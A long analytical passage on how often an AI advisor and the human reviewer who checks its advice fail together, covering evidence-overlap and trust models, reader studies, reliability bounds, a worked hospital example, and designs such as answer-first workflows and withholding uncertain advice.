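Amin and colleagues express the effect of assistance as the benefit of the AI's answer to a reviewer who uses it perfectly, minus the added loss from using it badly. The weak AI's answer could lower the loss by 0.009, but double counting raises it by 0.020. With 30 cues, the answer could lower the loss by 0.045 and double counting raises it by 0.027, so assistance lowers the reviewer's loss overall.

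The AI improves the reviewer's estimate only if

τA > (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1)

When less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the reviewer's, the right side is negative, so any AI helps. In the example, the AI needs more than 20 cues to help, and with more than about 33 it does better alone.

The reviewer and the AI together can beat both of them separately only if the overlap is below

½ + τH / (2(τ₀ + τH))

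which is 75% here. Take an AI with 30 cues, 24 of which the reviewer already has. The reviewer and the AI each have a loss of 0.500 alone, but the reviewer who sees the AI's answer has a loss of 0.511. Two equally good sources have produced something worse than either.

Amin and colleagues draw general conclusions about better AI by assuming that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves. This follows if the AI gathers new cues at random from a fixed pool, because cues the reviewer already has and cues the reviewer lacks then arrive in fixed proportions. The assumption may not hold if the AI gains access to a new kind of scan, or if reviewers stop looking for things the AI usually finds, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge. Their result that the AI alone eventually does best also assumes that the reviewer never learns about the overlap.

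The paper has no data. It uses squared-error loss, which would suit a pathologist estimating the percentage of tumour cells but doesn't give a joint failure rate for yes-or-no decisions.

### Yes-or-no decisions and trust

A second paper by the same group, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers decisions with two possible answers. In its model, each party's cues add up to a score that is positive if they favour one answer and negative if they favour the other. The reviewer chooses according to the sign of a weighted sum of the two scores.

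The weights depend on two features of the reviewer, *awareness* and *trust*. Awareness runs from 0 for a reviewer who ignores the overlap to 1 for one who allows for it fully. Trust multiplies the weight on the AI's score, so a reviewer with a trust of 0.5 gives the score half the weight that their own beliefs would justify.

Kong and colleagues report accuracy, but their equations also give the joint failure rate. The figures below are new calculations for the running example, assuming the two answers are equally common. An overlap of about 20% reproduces the 1.1% joint failure rate when the AI and the reviewer work separately.

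| Reviewer | *q*(wrong) | Joint failure | All wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 22% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Ignores the overlap, trust 0.285 | 27% | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| Ignores the overlap, full trust | 41% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Uses both scores perfectly | 45% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

A reviewer who makes the best possible use of the AI still errs on 45% of the cases the AI gets wrong. This reviewer has the most joint failures in the table but ties with the fully trusting reviewer for the fewest errors overall. The AI is usually right, so giving its evidence proper weight means sometimes following it when it is wrong. A high *q*(wrong) therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is biased or careless.

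This *q*(wrong) also changes when the AI changes. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the overlap stays the same, the ideal reviewer relies on the AI more, and *q*(wrong) rises from 45% to 57%. Joint failure falls to 1.4%, whereas an analyst who kept the old 45% would have predicted 1.1%.

A more accurate AI can make the team less accurate. Suppose 90% of the AI's evidence overlaps with the reviewer's, and the reviewer trusts the AI fully but ignores the overlap. If the AI's error rate falls from 34% to 25%, the team's rises from 10.6% to 11.0%, compared with 10% for the reviewer alone. The effect is small, and the team's error rate in this example can't exceed 11.3% even if all the AI's evidence is redundant. Double counting alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop in a team's accuracy.

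Lower trust protects the reviewer from a weak AI but makes less use of a strong one, so the best level of trust depends on the AI and the task. For a reviewer who ignores the overlap, assistance can do harm only if λ exceeds 1 minus half the trust level, a threshold of 50% at full trust and 75% at a trust level of 0.5.

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, whose accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with help. Workers helped by GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, less often than GPT-4o alone (88.4%). Those helped by Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone (79.5% and 78.7%).

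The estimated trust was 0.285. Overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and varied by subject from about 20% in mathematics to almost zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but were not enough to determine how aware of it they were.

These overlaps are much too low to test the model's most surprising prediction, that assistance can harm a reviewer who ignores the overlap. At a trust of 0.285, this would happen only if λ exceeded 86%. The study supports the less surprising prediction that a stronger AI moves a task towards the point where the AI does better alone.

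The low trust may also be partly an artefact of how Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence. They used how often the AI answered each question correctly over up to 50 attempts, but a worker saw only one response and could not know that figure. Even a perfectly rational worker might therefore seem to give the AI too little weight.

A simulation by Kong and colleagues gives some reason for this doubt. When a worker and the AI disagreed, the simulation replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 with Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest that workers could read and judge Llama's reasoning, which the simulated rule could not do.

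To use the model elsewhere, an analyst needs the reviewer's confidence before and after the advice, the AI's confidence, and the correct answers. Estimating awareness also requires pairing the same reviewers with AIs that overlap with them to different degrees. Few reader studies collect all of this data.

### When a team beats both its members

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* derives conditions that don't depend on a theory of evidence or trust. In terms of the event tree, a team is more accurate than its AI exactly when catches outnumber harmful overrides, and more accurate than the unaided reviewer exactly when more first answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

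In the running example, harmful overrides outnumber catches three to one, so the team is less accurate than the AI. In the bowel study, there were 1,199 catches and 424 harmful overrides, so the team was more accurate than the AI. It was also more accurate than the endoscopists alone, because they corrected 1,072 of their wrong first answers and changed only 713 right ones to wrong.

The paper proves a simpler version for teams that never change an answer on which the reviewer and the AI already agree. Such a team beats both the reviewer and the AI if and only if the reviewer is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI, and the AI is right more often than wrong when the reviewer gives way to it.

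Teams of a clinician and an AI outperformed both members in three of the paper's seven clinical studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer against its advice were wrong more often than right. In the ECG study, they were right 71 times and wrong 102 times. The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That may be so, but a more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overrule. This makes it harder for clinicians' overrides to be right more often than wrong, even if the clinicians behave no differently.

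Meeting these conditions doesn't make joint failure rare. The ideal reviewer in the classification model meets them, since it catches an AI error in 2.8% of cases and makes a harmful override in 0.8%, but it still lets through 45% of the AI's errors.

### Assuming independence once the truth is known

Researchers often assume that the AI and the person checking it err independently once the true answer is fixed. They can then calculate how often both are wrong from the separate error rates, without collecting answers from both to the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues criticise earlier methods of combining answers for depending on this assumption.

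Assuming independent errors can be harmless if the paper only needs a rate of disagreement. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* models a person whose trust depends on how often the AI contradicts them when they feel confident. With independent errors and two possible answers, the two error rates determine the rate of contradiction, which is 14% for error rates of 5% and 10%. Allowing for the running example's shared difficulty lowers this to 12.8%, which would hardly change the person's trust, although the chance that both are wrong more than doubles.

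The independence assumption matters much more when agreement counts as evidence. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two alarms, it is 83% if the doctor and the AI err independently, which Amin and colleagues justify by having the two use different evidence. If both instead looked at the same scan, and their scores had a correlation of 0.4 among sick people and among healthy people, the probability after two alarms would be only 39%.

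## Working an estimate through and judging the claim

Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that having a radiologist check its AI's advice will cut the AI's errors by a factor of 12. The supplier gets this figure by dividing 1 by 0.085, since the radiologist working alone errs on 8.5% of cases. The AI errs on 4.8%. Both rates come from the invented table of 1,000 cases, in which the AI and the radiologist, working separately, were both wrong on 13. A more careful estimate from the same rates gives a factor of about 1.6.

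### Three estimates from the same error rates

Let 90% of the cases be easy and 10% hard. The AI errs on 2% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones, and the unaided reviewer errs on 5% and 40%. The overall rates are then

*p* = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 4.8%

*k* = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 8.5%

If the errors were independent, joint failure would be 0.048 × 0.085 = 0.41%.

To allow for shared difficulty, multiply within each class and then add:

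0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.09% + 1.20% = 1.29%

That is 12.9 cases in 1,000, which matches the 13 in the table. Dividing by the AI's 4.8% error rate gives 27% for *k*(wrong), the reviewer's unaided error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong.

The hospital has no reader study, so the analyst has to assume a value for influence. Take *d* = 0.5, THERP's high level, which means that wrong advice spoils half of the answers the reviewer would have got right. After wrong advice, the reviewer errs on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5% of easy cases and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 70% of hard ones. Joint failure is then

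0.9 × 0.02 × 0.525 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.945% + 2.1% = 3.05%

This is about seven and a half times the figure for independent errors. The reviewer misses 63% of the AI's errors, so the check reduces them by a factor of 4.8 ÷ 3.05, or about 1.6.

### Counting all the wrong decisions

The figure of 1.6 covers only errors that start with the AI. In 10,000 cases, the unaided reviewer makes 850 errors, 129 of them on cases the AI also gets wrong. The other 721 are on cases the AI gets right. If the AI's correct advice prevents half of these 721 errors, about 360 remain. Adding the 305 joint failures gives 665 wrong final decisions, or 6.65%.

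That is between the error rates of the AI alone (4.8%) and the reviewer alone (8.5%), as it has to be when the reviewer copies the AI at random. The check catches about 175 of the AI's errors and introduces about 360 new ones. It could still be worth having if the errors it catches are missed cancers and the new ones are needless recalls, so the hospital should repeat the calculation for each kind of error.

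The estimate favors the system because it assumes that right advice corrects half of the reviewer's errors, and nothing in the hospital's data supports that assumption. If right advice corrected none of them, 10.3% of final decisions would be wrong, which is worse than having no AI. With joint failure at 3.05%, right advice has to correct at least 24% of the reviewer's errors for the pair to match the reviewer alone, and at least 76% to match the AI alone. In the bowel study, the net figure was 61%.

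### When the field has more hard cases

The classes become useful when the case mix changes. Keep the error rates within each class and change only the share of hard cases:

| | 5% hard | 10% hard | 20% hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 3.4% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| Unaided reviewer error rate | 6.75% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Joint failure, if independent | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.91% |
| Joint failure, shared difficulty only | 0.70% | 1.29% | 2.48% |
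| Joint failure, with influence | 2.05% | 3.05% | 5.04% |
| All wrong final decisions | 5.1% | 6.65% | 9.8% |

If the trial had 10% hard cases and the field has 20%, joint failure in the field is 5.04%. Joint failure in the trial was 7.5 times the product of the two error rates. Applying that multiplier to the field's product of 0.91% gives 6.8%, which is too high. Carrying over the reviewer's 63% error rate after wrong advice gives 4.8%, which is closer.

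Strigini and colleagues note that reusing rates like this is safe if all the cases in a class are equally difficult, which is often hard to tell. They also warn that a large change in the case mix can change how people behave. The analyst can allow for this by using a range. If *d* in the field could be from 0.4 to 0.6, joint failure is between 4.5% and 5.6%.

### Which input matters most

With the original case mix, joint failure rises in a straight line with *d*, from 1.29% when the advice has no influence to 4.8% when the reviewer copies everything:

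joint failure = 1.29% + *d* × 3.51%

| *d* | Joint failure | All wrong decisions, same *d* after right advice | All wrong decisions, right advice doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.05 (low) | 1.5% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.14 (moderate) | 1.8% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 (high) | 3.0% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| 0.75 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| 1 (complete) | 4.8% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions, so the total means little unless the analyst states what they assume about right advice.

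To compare *d* with the other inputs, change each one by half its value in both directions and leave the rest alone.

| Input | Starting value | Joint failure, input halved | Joint failure, input raised by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate, hard cases | 30% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Share of hard cases | 10% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| *d* after wrong advice | 0.5 | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| AI error rate, easy cases | 2% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
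| Reviewer error rate, hard cases | 40% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Reviewer error rate, easy cases | 5% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

The top three inputs matter about equally, but the analyst knows some better than others. Running the AI on a few thousand old cases with known answers takes few resources and gives its error rates quite precisely. The hospital can count its own hard cases. But the positive values of *d* from the reader studies range from 0.12 to 0.71, which puts joint failure anywhere from 1.7% to 3.8%. So *d* is usually the input most worth measuring.

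The reviewer's unaided accuracy matters surprisingly little. Under independence, a reviewer who makes half as many errors halves joint failure. Here, halving the reviewer's error rate in both classes lowers it only from 3.05% to 2.7%, because most joint failures come from wrong advice overturning a right answer. (A better reviewer may also be harder to mislead, but that would be a change in *d*.)

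### Six errors in fifteen

Now suppose the hospital runs a small reader study. Reviewers see the AI's advice on a random 15 of the cases it got wrong, and their final decision is wrong on 6. The estimate of *q*(wrong), the error rate after wrong advice, is 40%, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 68%. Multiplying by the AI's 4.8% gives the joint failure rate:

| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
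|---|---|---|---|
| *q*(wrong) | 16% | 40% | 68% |
| Joint failure | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| Factor by which the check reduces AI errors | 6.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The AI's error rate is uncertain too. If it comes from 48 errors in 1,000 cases, its interval is about 3.6% to 6.3%. Including this uncertainty widens the interval for joint failure by only about a tenth on a logarithmic scale, because the estimate from 15 cases is much less certain than the one from 1,000. Multiplying the two upper limits would give 4.3%, which overstates the uncertainty, since both estimates are unlikely to be that much too low.

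Fifteen cases are too few to show whether the advice influenced anyone, because the interval includes both 27%, the rate with no influence, and the 63% that high dependence predicts. If we treat the 27% as known, the estimate of *d* is 0.18, with a range from −0.14 to 0.56. But the study is large enough to reject the supplier's factor of 12, which requires a *q*(wrong) of 8.5%.

What if the reviewers had caught all 15 errors? Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give the standard upper limit after *N* tests without a failure, where α is 5% for 95% confidence:

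upper limit = 1 − α^(1/*N*), or roughly ln(1/α) / *N*

If the reviewer catches 15 wrong recommendations in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is 18%. The AI and the reviewer could then still fail together in 0.9% of cases, more than twice the rate for independent errors. To support a claim that the check cuts errors by a factor of ten, the reviewer has to catch 29 wrong recommendations without a miss at 95% confidence, or 44 at 99%, the level that Britain's nuclear regulator recommends for software tests. The test cases also have to resemble the AI's errors in the field, and someone has to know the right answers.

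Bishop and Povyakalo extend the formula to systems that engineers can only test part by part, without assuming that the parts fail independently. In the worst case for a two-part system, the parts always fail together, so a clean test of either part is evidence about both. A thousand clean tests of each part then give the same limit as 2,000 clean tests of the whole system, about 0.15%.

Adding a reviewer's tests to an AI's in this way would be a mistake. A reviewer who does well without advice may still follow wrong advice, so only the AI's tests count towards the limit. An AI that errs on 4.8% of cases won't pass a thousand tests in a row either, but it might complete a thousand without making one particular rare and serious error, such as a tenfold overdose. The limit on joint failure for that error would then be 0.3%, assuming the reviewer never catches it.

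### When there are few data or none

Without data on cases where the advice was wrong, the analyst can still use the AI's error rate, 4.8% here, as an upper limit on joint failure. If the hospital could accept that rate of uncaught errors, it doesn't need to claim that the human check catches any.

If not, the next step is to screen with high dependence, which gives 3.05%. An analyst who has only the reviewer's overall error rate would get 4.8% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.085) = 2.6%, which leaves out part of the shared difficulty. A result below the hospital's limit is provisional because some readers in the studies did worse than high dependence predicts.

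A pessimistic screening value also doesn't show that the person can do the job at all. The reviewer may, for example, have too little time to open the case. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), therefore tells them to be cautious when a company uses such values to avoid studying the task.

Engineers who assess pairs of software channels have a more formal method. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) developed it in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, after talking to engineers who had to show that a two-channel protection system would fail no more than once in a million demands. The engineers estimated the channels' failure rates at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. They believed both figures were very pessimistic, so they multiplied them and argued that the pessimism would outweigh any dependence between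 the channels.

Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this offsets an optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one without measuring either. An analyst who raised the two error rates to 6% and 10% "to be safe" and multiplied them would get a joint failure rate of 0.6%, far below the hospital's 3.05%. To reach 3.05% by multiplying, the analyst would have to raise the rates to about 13% and 23%.

Their alternative asks the assessor for one number, the *doubt* *D*. It is the probability that the two channels fail together more often than they would if they were independent. If they don't, joint failure is at most the product of the two rates. If they do, it is at most the smaller rate. The most pessimistic belief consistent with *D* puts all the probability on those two upper limits, so the expected rate can't exceed their weighted average. For advice that the reviewer sees, the second limit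 has to be *p*, even if the reviewer is the more accurate of the two:

P(both wrong) ≤ (1 − *D*) × *p* × *k* + *D* × *p*

This is THERP's equation multiplied by *p*, with *D* in place of *d*, although *D* describes what the assessor believes and *d* describes what the reviewer does. A doubt of 10% gives 0.85%, and a doubt of 50% gives 2.6%, the same result as applying high dependence to the overall *k*.

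An estimate of *D* could come from engineers' judgment or from experimental data. Littlewood and Povyakalo found safety engineers willing to say they were 90% confident that two channels would fail independently. They point out that exact independence is a single point on a continuous scale, so the claim should be that the channels are no worse than independent. Their only data come from Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which a statistical test failed to reject that claim for 139 of 162 pairs of programs. They take the other 14% as an estimate of the doubt. That seems too low, since failing to reject a claim doesn't confirm it.

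For an AI and a reviewer, a doubt of 10% or 14% is too low to be credible. Joint errors usually exceeded chance even when the two worked separately, and the AI's influence on the reviewer tends to add more. With a doubt of 90%, the bound is 4.4%, hardly better than *p*.

The argument works for any threshold, not just the product. An assessor who is 80% sure that joint failure is no more than 3.05% can use 0.8 × 3.05% + 0.2 × 4.8% = 3.4%. This is probably the most useful form of the method for AI advice, because the assessor can base the threshold on reader studies.

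The bound also falls as evidence builds up. In one example, two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and the doubt is 10%. The bound starts at about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound falls to about 1 in 48,000 and the doubt to 3.7%.

With the hospital's error rates and a doubt of 50%, 100 audited cases with no joint failure would lower the bound on the expected joint failure rate from 2.6% to 0.7%. But the ordinary 95% limit after 100 clean cases is still 3%. Auditors also have to look for joint failures, the errors they are most likely to miss. At a true rate of 3.05%, the hospital would normally find a few in its first hundred cases, and this version of the method would no longer apply.

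Later work questions whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) build this doubt into the bound in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. In an example in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor with such doubts is less confident than one without them after the same number of clean tests. This is relevant to a person reading cases one after another, since reading well in the morning may be weak evidence of how well they read when tired in the afternoon.

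Other bounds in this literature don't carry over to an AI or a reviewer who errs on several cases in a hundred. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, study systems in which one channel may be perfect, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, allow it to be nearly perfect.

A hospital that can't get enough data beforehand can start with limited use of the AI and expand it only as safe operation builds confidence, if it follows up the patients and records what the AI advised. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose this kind of gradual expansion for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

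### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should first ask which errors the factor reduces. In the example, the check reduces the AI's errors by a factor of 1.6. The AI also reduces the reviewer's errors by a factor of 1.3 (from 8.5% to 6.65%), if correct advice helps the reviewer as much as assumed. A supplier could call either figure the benefit of combining the AI and the reviewer, but neither shows that the pair is safer than the AI alone.

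The next question is why the reviewer would notice an error that the AI didn't. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group asked much the same question about human checkers in its 2009 report *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, and wanted a separate answer for each type of error. For example, one worker may have to check that another has opened a valve. If the worker responsible for the valve forgets it, he may never ask for the check. If he opens the wrong one, he may lead the checker to it. The report gives the check no credit for catching either error.

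Similarly, if an AI leaves a case off the list for review, nobody reviews it. If it summarises the wrong patient's record, a reviewer who reads only the summary won't notice the mistake. The report assigns complete dependence when nobody can say why the checker should do better, and low dependence only when the checker is sufficiently independent and the check is designed to reveal the error.

The estimate depends on whether the check happens as described. The fuel-storage report gives credit only for checks that a written procedure requires and that leave records, and it tells assessors to confirm what people actually do. It also warns that the first person may take less care because someone else will check. An AI won't relax because a person will check its advice, but its developers might accept a higher error rate for that reason. ONR's guide asks inspectors to look for people relying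 too much on automated protection, and it expects companies to test how much their results depend on assumptions about the operators.

The assessor also needs two counts: how many times reviewers saw wrong advice, and how many of those times their final decision was wrong. With these, anyone can work out the interval. If the supplier has no such counts, the assessor can turn Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound around and calculate the largest doubt that the claim allows:

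largest doubt = (claimed joint failure − *pk*) / (*p* − *pk*)

Suppose the supplier weakens its claim from 0.41% to 1%. The supplier's doubt can then be at most (1 − 0.41) / (4.8 − 0.41) = 13%, so it must be at least 87% sure that joint failures are no more common than chance would produce. Littlewood and Povyakalo think this kind of challenge may be the best use of their work, because it shows what someone has to believe to make the claim.

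The process industry also limits how much risk reduction can be credited to a person. The fuel-storage report credits an operator's response to an ordinary alarm with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, unless the whole alarm system meets a stricter standard. Slides from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, HSL (2016), give a similar limit for ordinary control systems, including their operators. The supplier's factor of 12 would exceed both limits, but they are conventions, and a factor of eight would need just as much evidence.

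### Signs of a bad estimate

Some mistakes are visible in the estimate itself, and the example shows how much each one changes the result.

| Sign | What the analyst reports | Better figure |
|---|---|---|
| The check counts as independent | Joint failure of 0.41% | 3.05% |
| The average error rate serves as the baseline | Influence of 55 percentage points | 37 points |
| The analyst uses the trial's case mix unchanged | Joint failure of 3.05% | 5.04%, if 20% of field cases are hard |
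| The study has no results for wrong advice | 22% fewer errors than the reviewer alone | Joint failure up from 1.29% to 3.05% |

The case-mix error can go either way, since a trial with more hard cases than the field would overstate joint failure.

An analyst can correct a baseline or reweight the classes afterwards, but can't make up for missing results from cases where the AI's advice was wrong. When those results are missing, the fuel-storage report's rule is to claim no reduction in risk from the check. For the hospital, that means using the AI's own error rate of 4.8%.

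## Changing the arrangement to reduce dependence

If an estimate shows that the check catches too few errors, the hospital can redesign it. Suppose wrong advice spoils a share *d* of the reviewer's right answers and never leads them to correct a wrong one. Joint failure then has two parts:

joint failure = (1 − *d*) × *S* + *d* × *p*

Here *S* is the rate at which the AI and the reviewer both err when they work separately. Keeping the advice from swaying the reviewer lowers *d*, and making the two struggle with different cases lowers *S*. In the running example, *d* is 36%, *S* is 1.1% and *p* is 5%, which gives 2.5%.

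| Change | *k*(wrong) | *q*(wrong) | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Halve *d* | 22% | 36% | 1.8% |
| Halve the reviewer's errors on hard cases | 12% | 44% | 2.2% |
| Both | 12% | 28% | 1.4% |

Reducing influence helps more here because most joint failures come from the second part of the formula.

### Answering before the advice appears

The simplest way to reduce the AI's influence on the reviewer is to record the reviewer's answer before showing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's opinion together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after answering. The error rates below are for the findings on which experts are most likely to agree.

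| | Advice shown at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after wrong advice | 38% | 34% |
| Wrong after right advice | 4% | 6% |

The four-point improvement after wrong advice could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it may not be worth having. If the AI erred on 6% of these findings, as it did across all findings, answering first would lower joint failure from 2.3% to 2.0% but raise the total error rate from 6.0% to 7.7%.

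Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice hardly used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers where they and the AI disagreed. They spent no longer on each X-ray, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

Committing to an answer first doesn't guarantee a low *d*. The endoscopists in the bowel study also answered first, and wrong advice still overturned 36% of their correct diagnoses.

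*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a more recent trial, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 before or after forming their own opinion on difficult cases. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% without it. The three-point difference wasn't significant, but the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could also be chance. The paper doesn't split its results by whether the AI was right, so they don't give *q*(wrong). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies that also looked at overall performance. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed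 over to the other.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues mentioned earlier, the model often repeated the doctor's diagnoses when it answered after the doctor, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer. To keep the two answers separate, the software has to generate the AI's answer without giving the model the doctor's.

Complete separation can also increase joint failure. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets to simulate a scheme in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. The scheme was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice overall, but 12 points less accurate where the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, so joint failure rose by almost 3 points.

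When the first person is right and the AI is wrong, the scheme succeeds only if the second person agrees with the first, which happened 47% of the time. People who saw wrong advice kept their right answer 80% of the time, so ordinary advice was safer in these cases. In the running example, the scheme would be safer, because the reviewer keeps only 64% of right answers after wrong advice, while a second unaided reviewer would agree with a correct first one about 80% of the time. Joint failure would fall from 2.5% to 1.9%. The scheme needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

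### Making people stop and think

*Cognitive forcing functions* are design features that interrupt quick, habitual judgments. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in an experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

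People without AI erred on 51% of the questions the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's suggestion immediately erred on 92% of them, and those with a forcing function erred on 73%. In the model, *d* after wrong advice fell from 84% to 45% with the forcing function, and joint failure fell from 23% to 18%. But overall accuracy was almost the same (56% and 57%), which implies that accuracy after right advice fell from about 72% to 67%.

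The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another. None of them asked people to give reasons, so the experiment is better evidence for adding a delay or an extra step than for asking reviewers why the AI might be wrong. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can reduce performance. Choosing a design by asking users which one they like is also risky, because in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the people who most liked and trusted the system did worse when the AI was wrong.

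### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help a reviewer find evidence without saying what it concludes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studied this with online workers who checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. A fact-checking AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. The researchers accepted its verdict when it was confident and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time.

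Different groups of workers then saw different parts of the AI's output. Verdicts and confidence scores led them to rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted passages helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences from 89.3% to 91.3%, which implies an accuracy of about 85% on the 280 that people checked.

However, nobody checked the other 1,638 sentences, which contained about 125 of the AI's 236 errors. The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared as the workers gained practice, and some of the more leading kinds of help became harmful. An arrangement that works in the first month may therefore need retesting later.

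*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tried another way of hiding the AI's verdict, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. People who answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers were about as accurate as unaided people, whether the AI was right or wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped people when the AI was right, but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong.

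### Withholding unreliable advice

Software that could recognise wrong advice could hide it, and the reviewer would presumably then decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician chose treatments for three patients without AI and six with it. The AI estimated the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. For about half the clinicians, the software replaced the AI's wrong estimates, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you".

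| Error on these decisions | No AI | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong decision | 38% | 50% | 45% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice prevented the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the absence of AI advice about a disease to mean that the patient didn't have it, much as an unmarked X-ray can reassure a radiologist. Yet they had all confirmed beforehand that the message didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, though this comparison was exploratory.

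The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. A hospital's software would have to rely on something like the AI's own confidence, so it would still show wrong advice when that confidence was high.

Withholding some advice can also change how people respond to the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had an AI randomly withhold advice on some financial decisions. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of its remaining advice, while others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was better. When an AI sometimes gives wrong advice, greater acceptance could raise *d* for the errors it still makes.

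*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a keynote talk that proposed a different rule, based on a study of 227 radiologists that found uncertain AI advice reduced their accuracy. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure themselves. This would limit the AI's influence on clinicians, but no human would check the AI's confident errors.

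### Making the AI and the reviewer err on different cases

None of these changes makes the hard cases easier. One way to make them easier is to give the reviewer information the AI doesn't have, such as an earlier scan or a conversation with the patient. New information can also help a reviewer out of a wrong mindset, and the nuclear methods account for this.

The model by Amin and colleagues shows why the source of the information matters. In one case, a reviewer and an AI each have 30 pieces of evidence, 20 of them shared. If ten of the reviewer's shared pieces are replaced with ten that the AI lacks, the reviewer alone is no more accurate, with a loss still at 0.500, but the loss with advice falls from 0.481 to 0.407.

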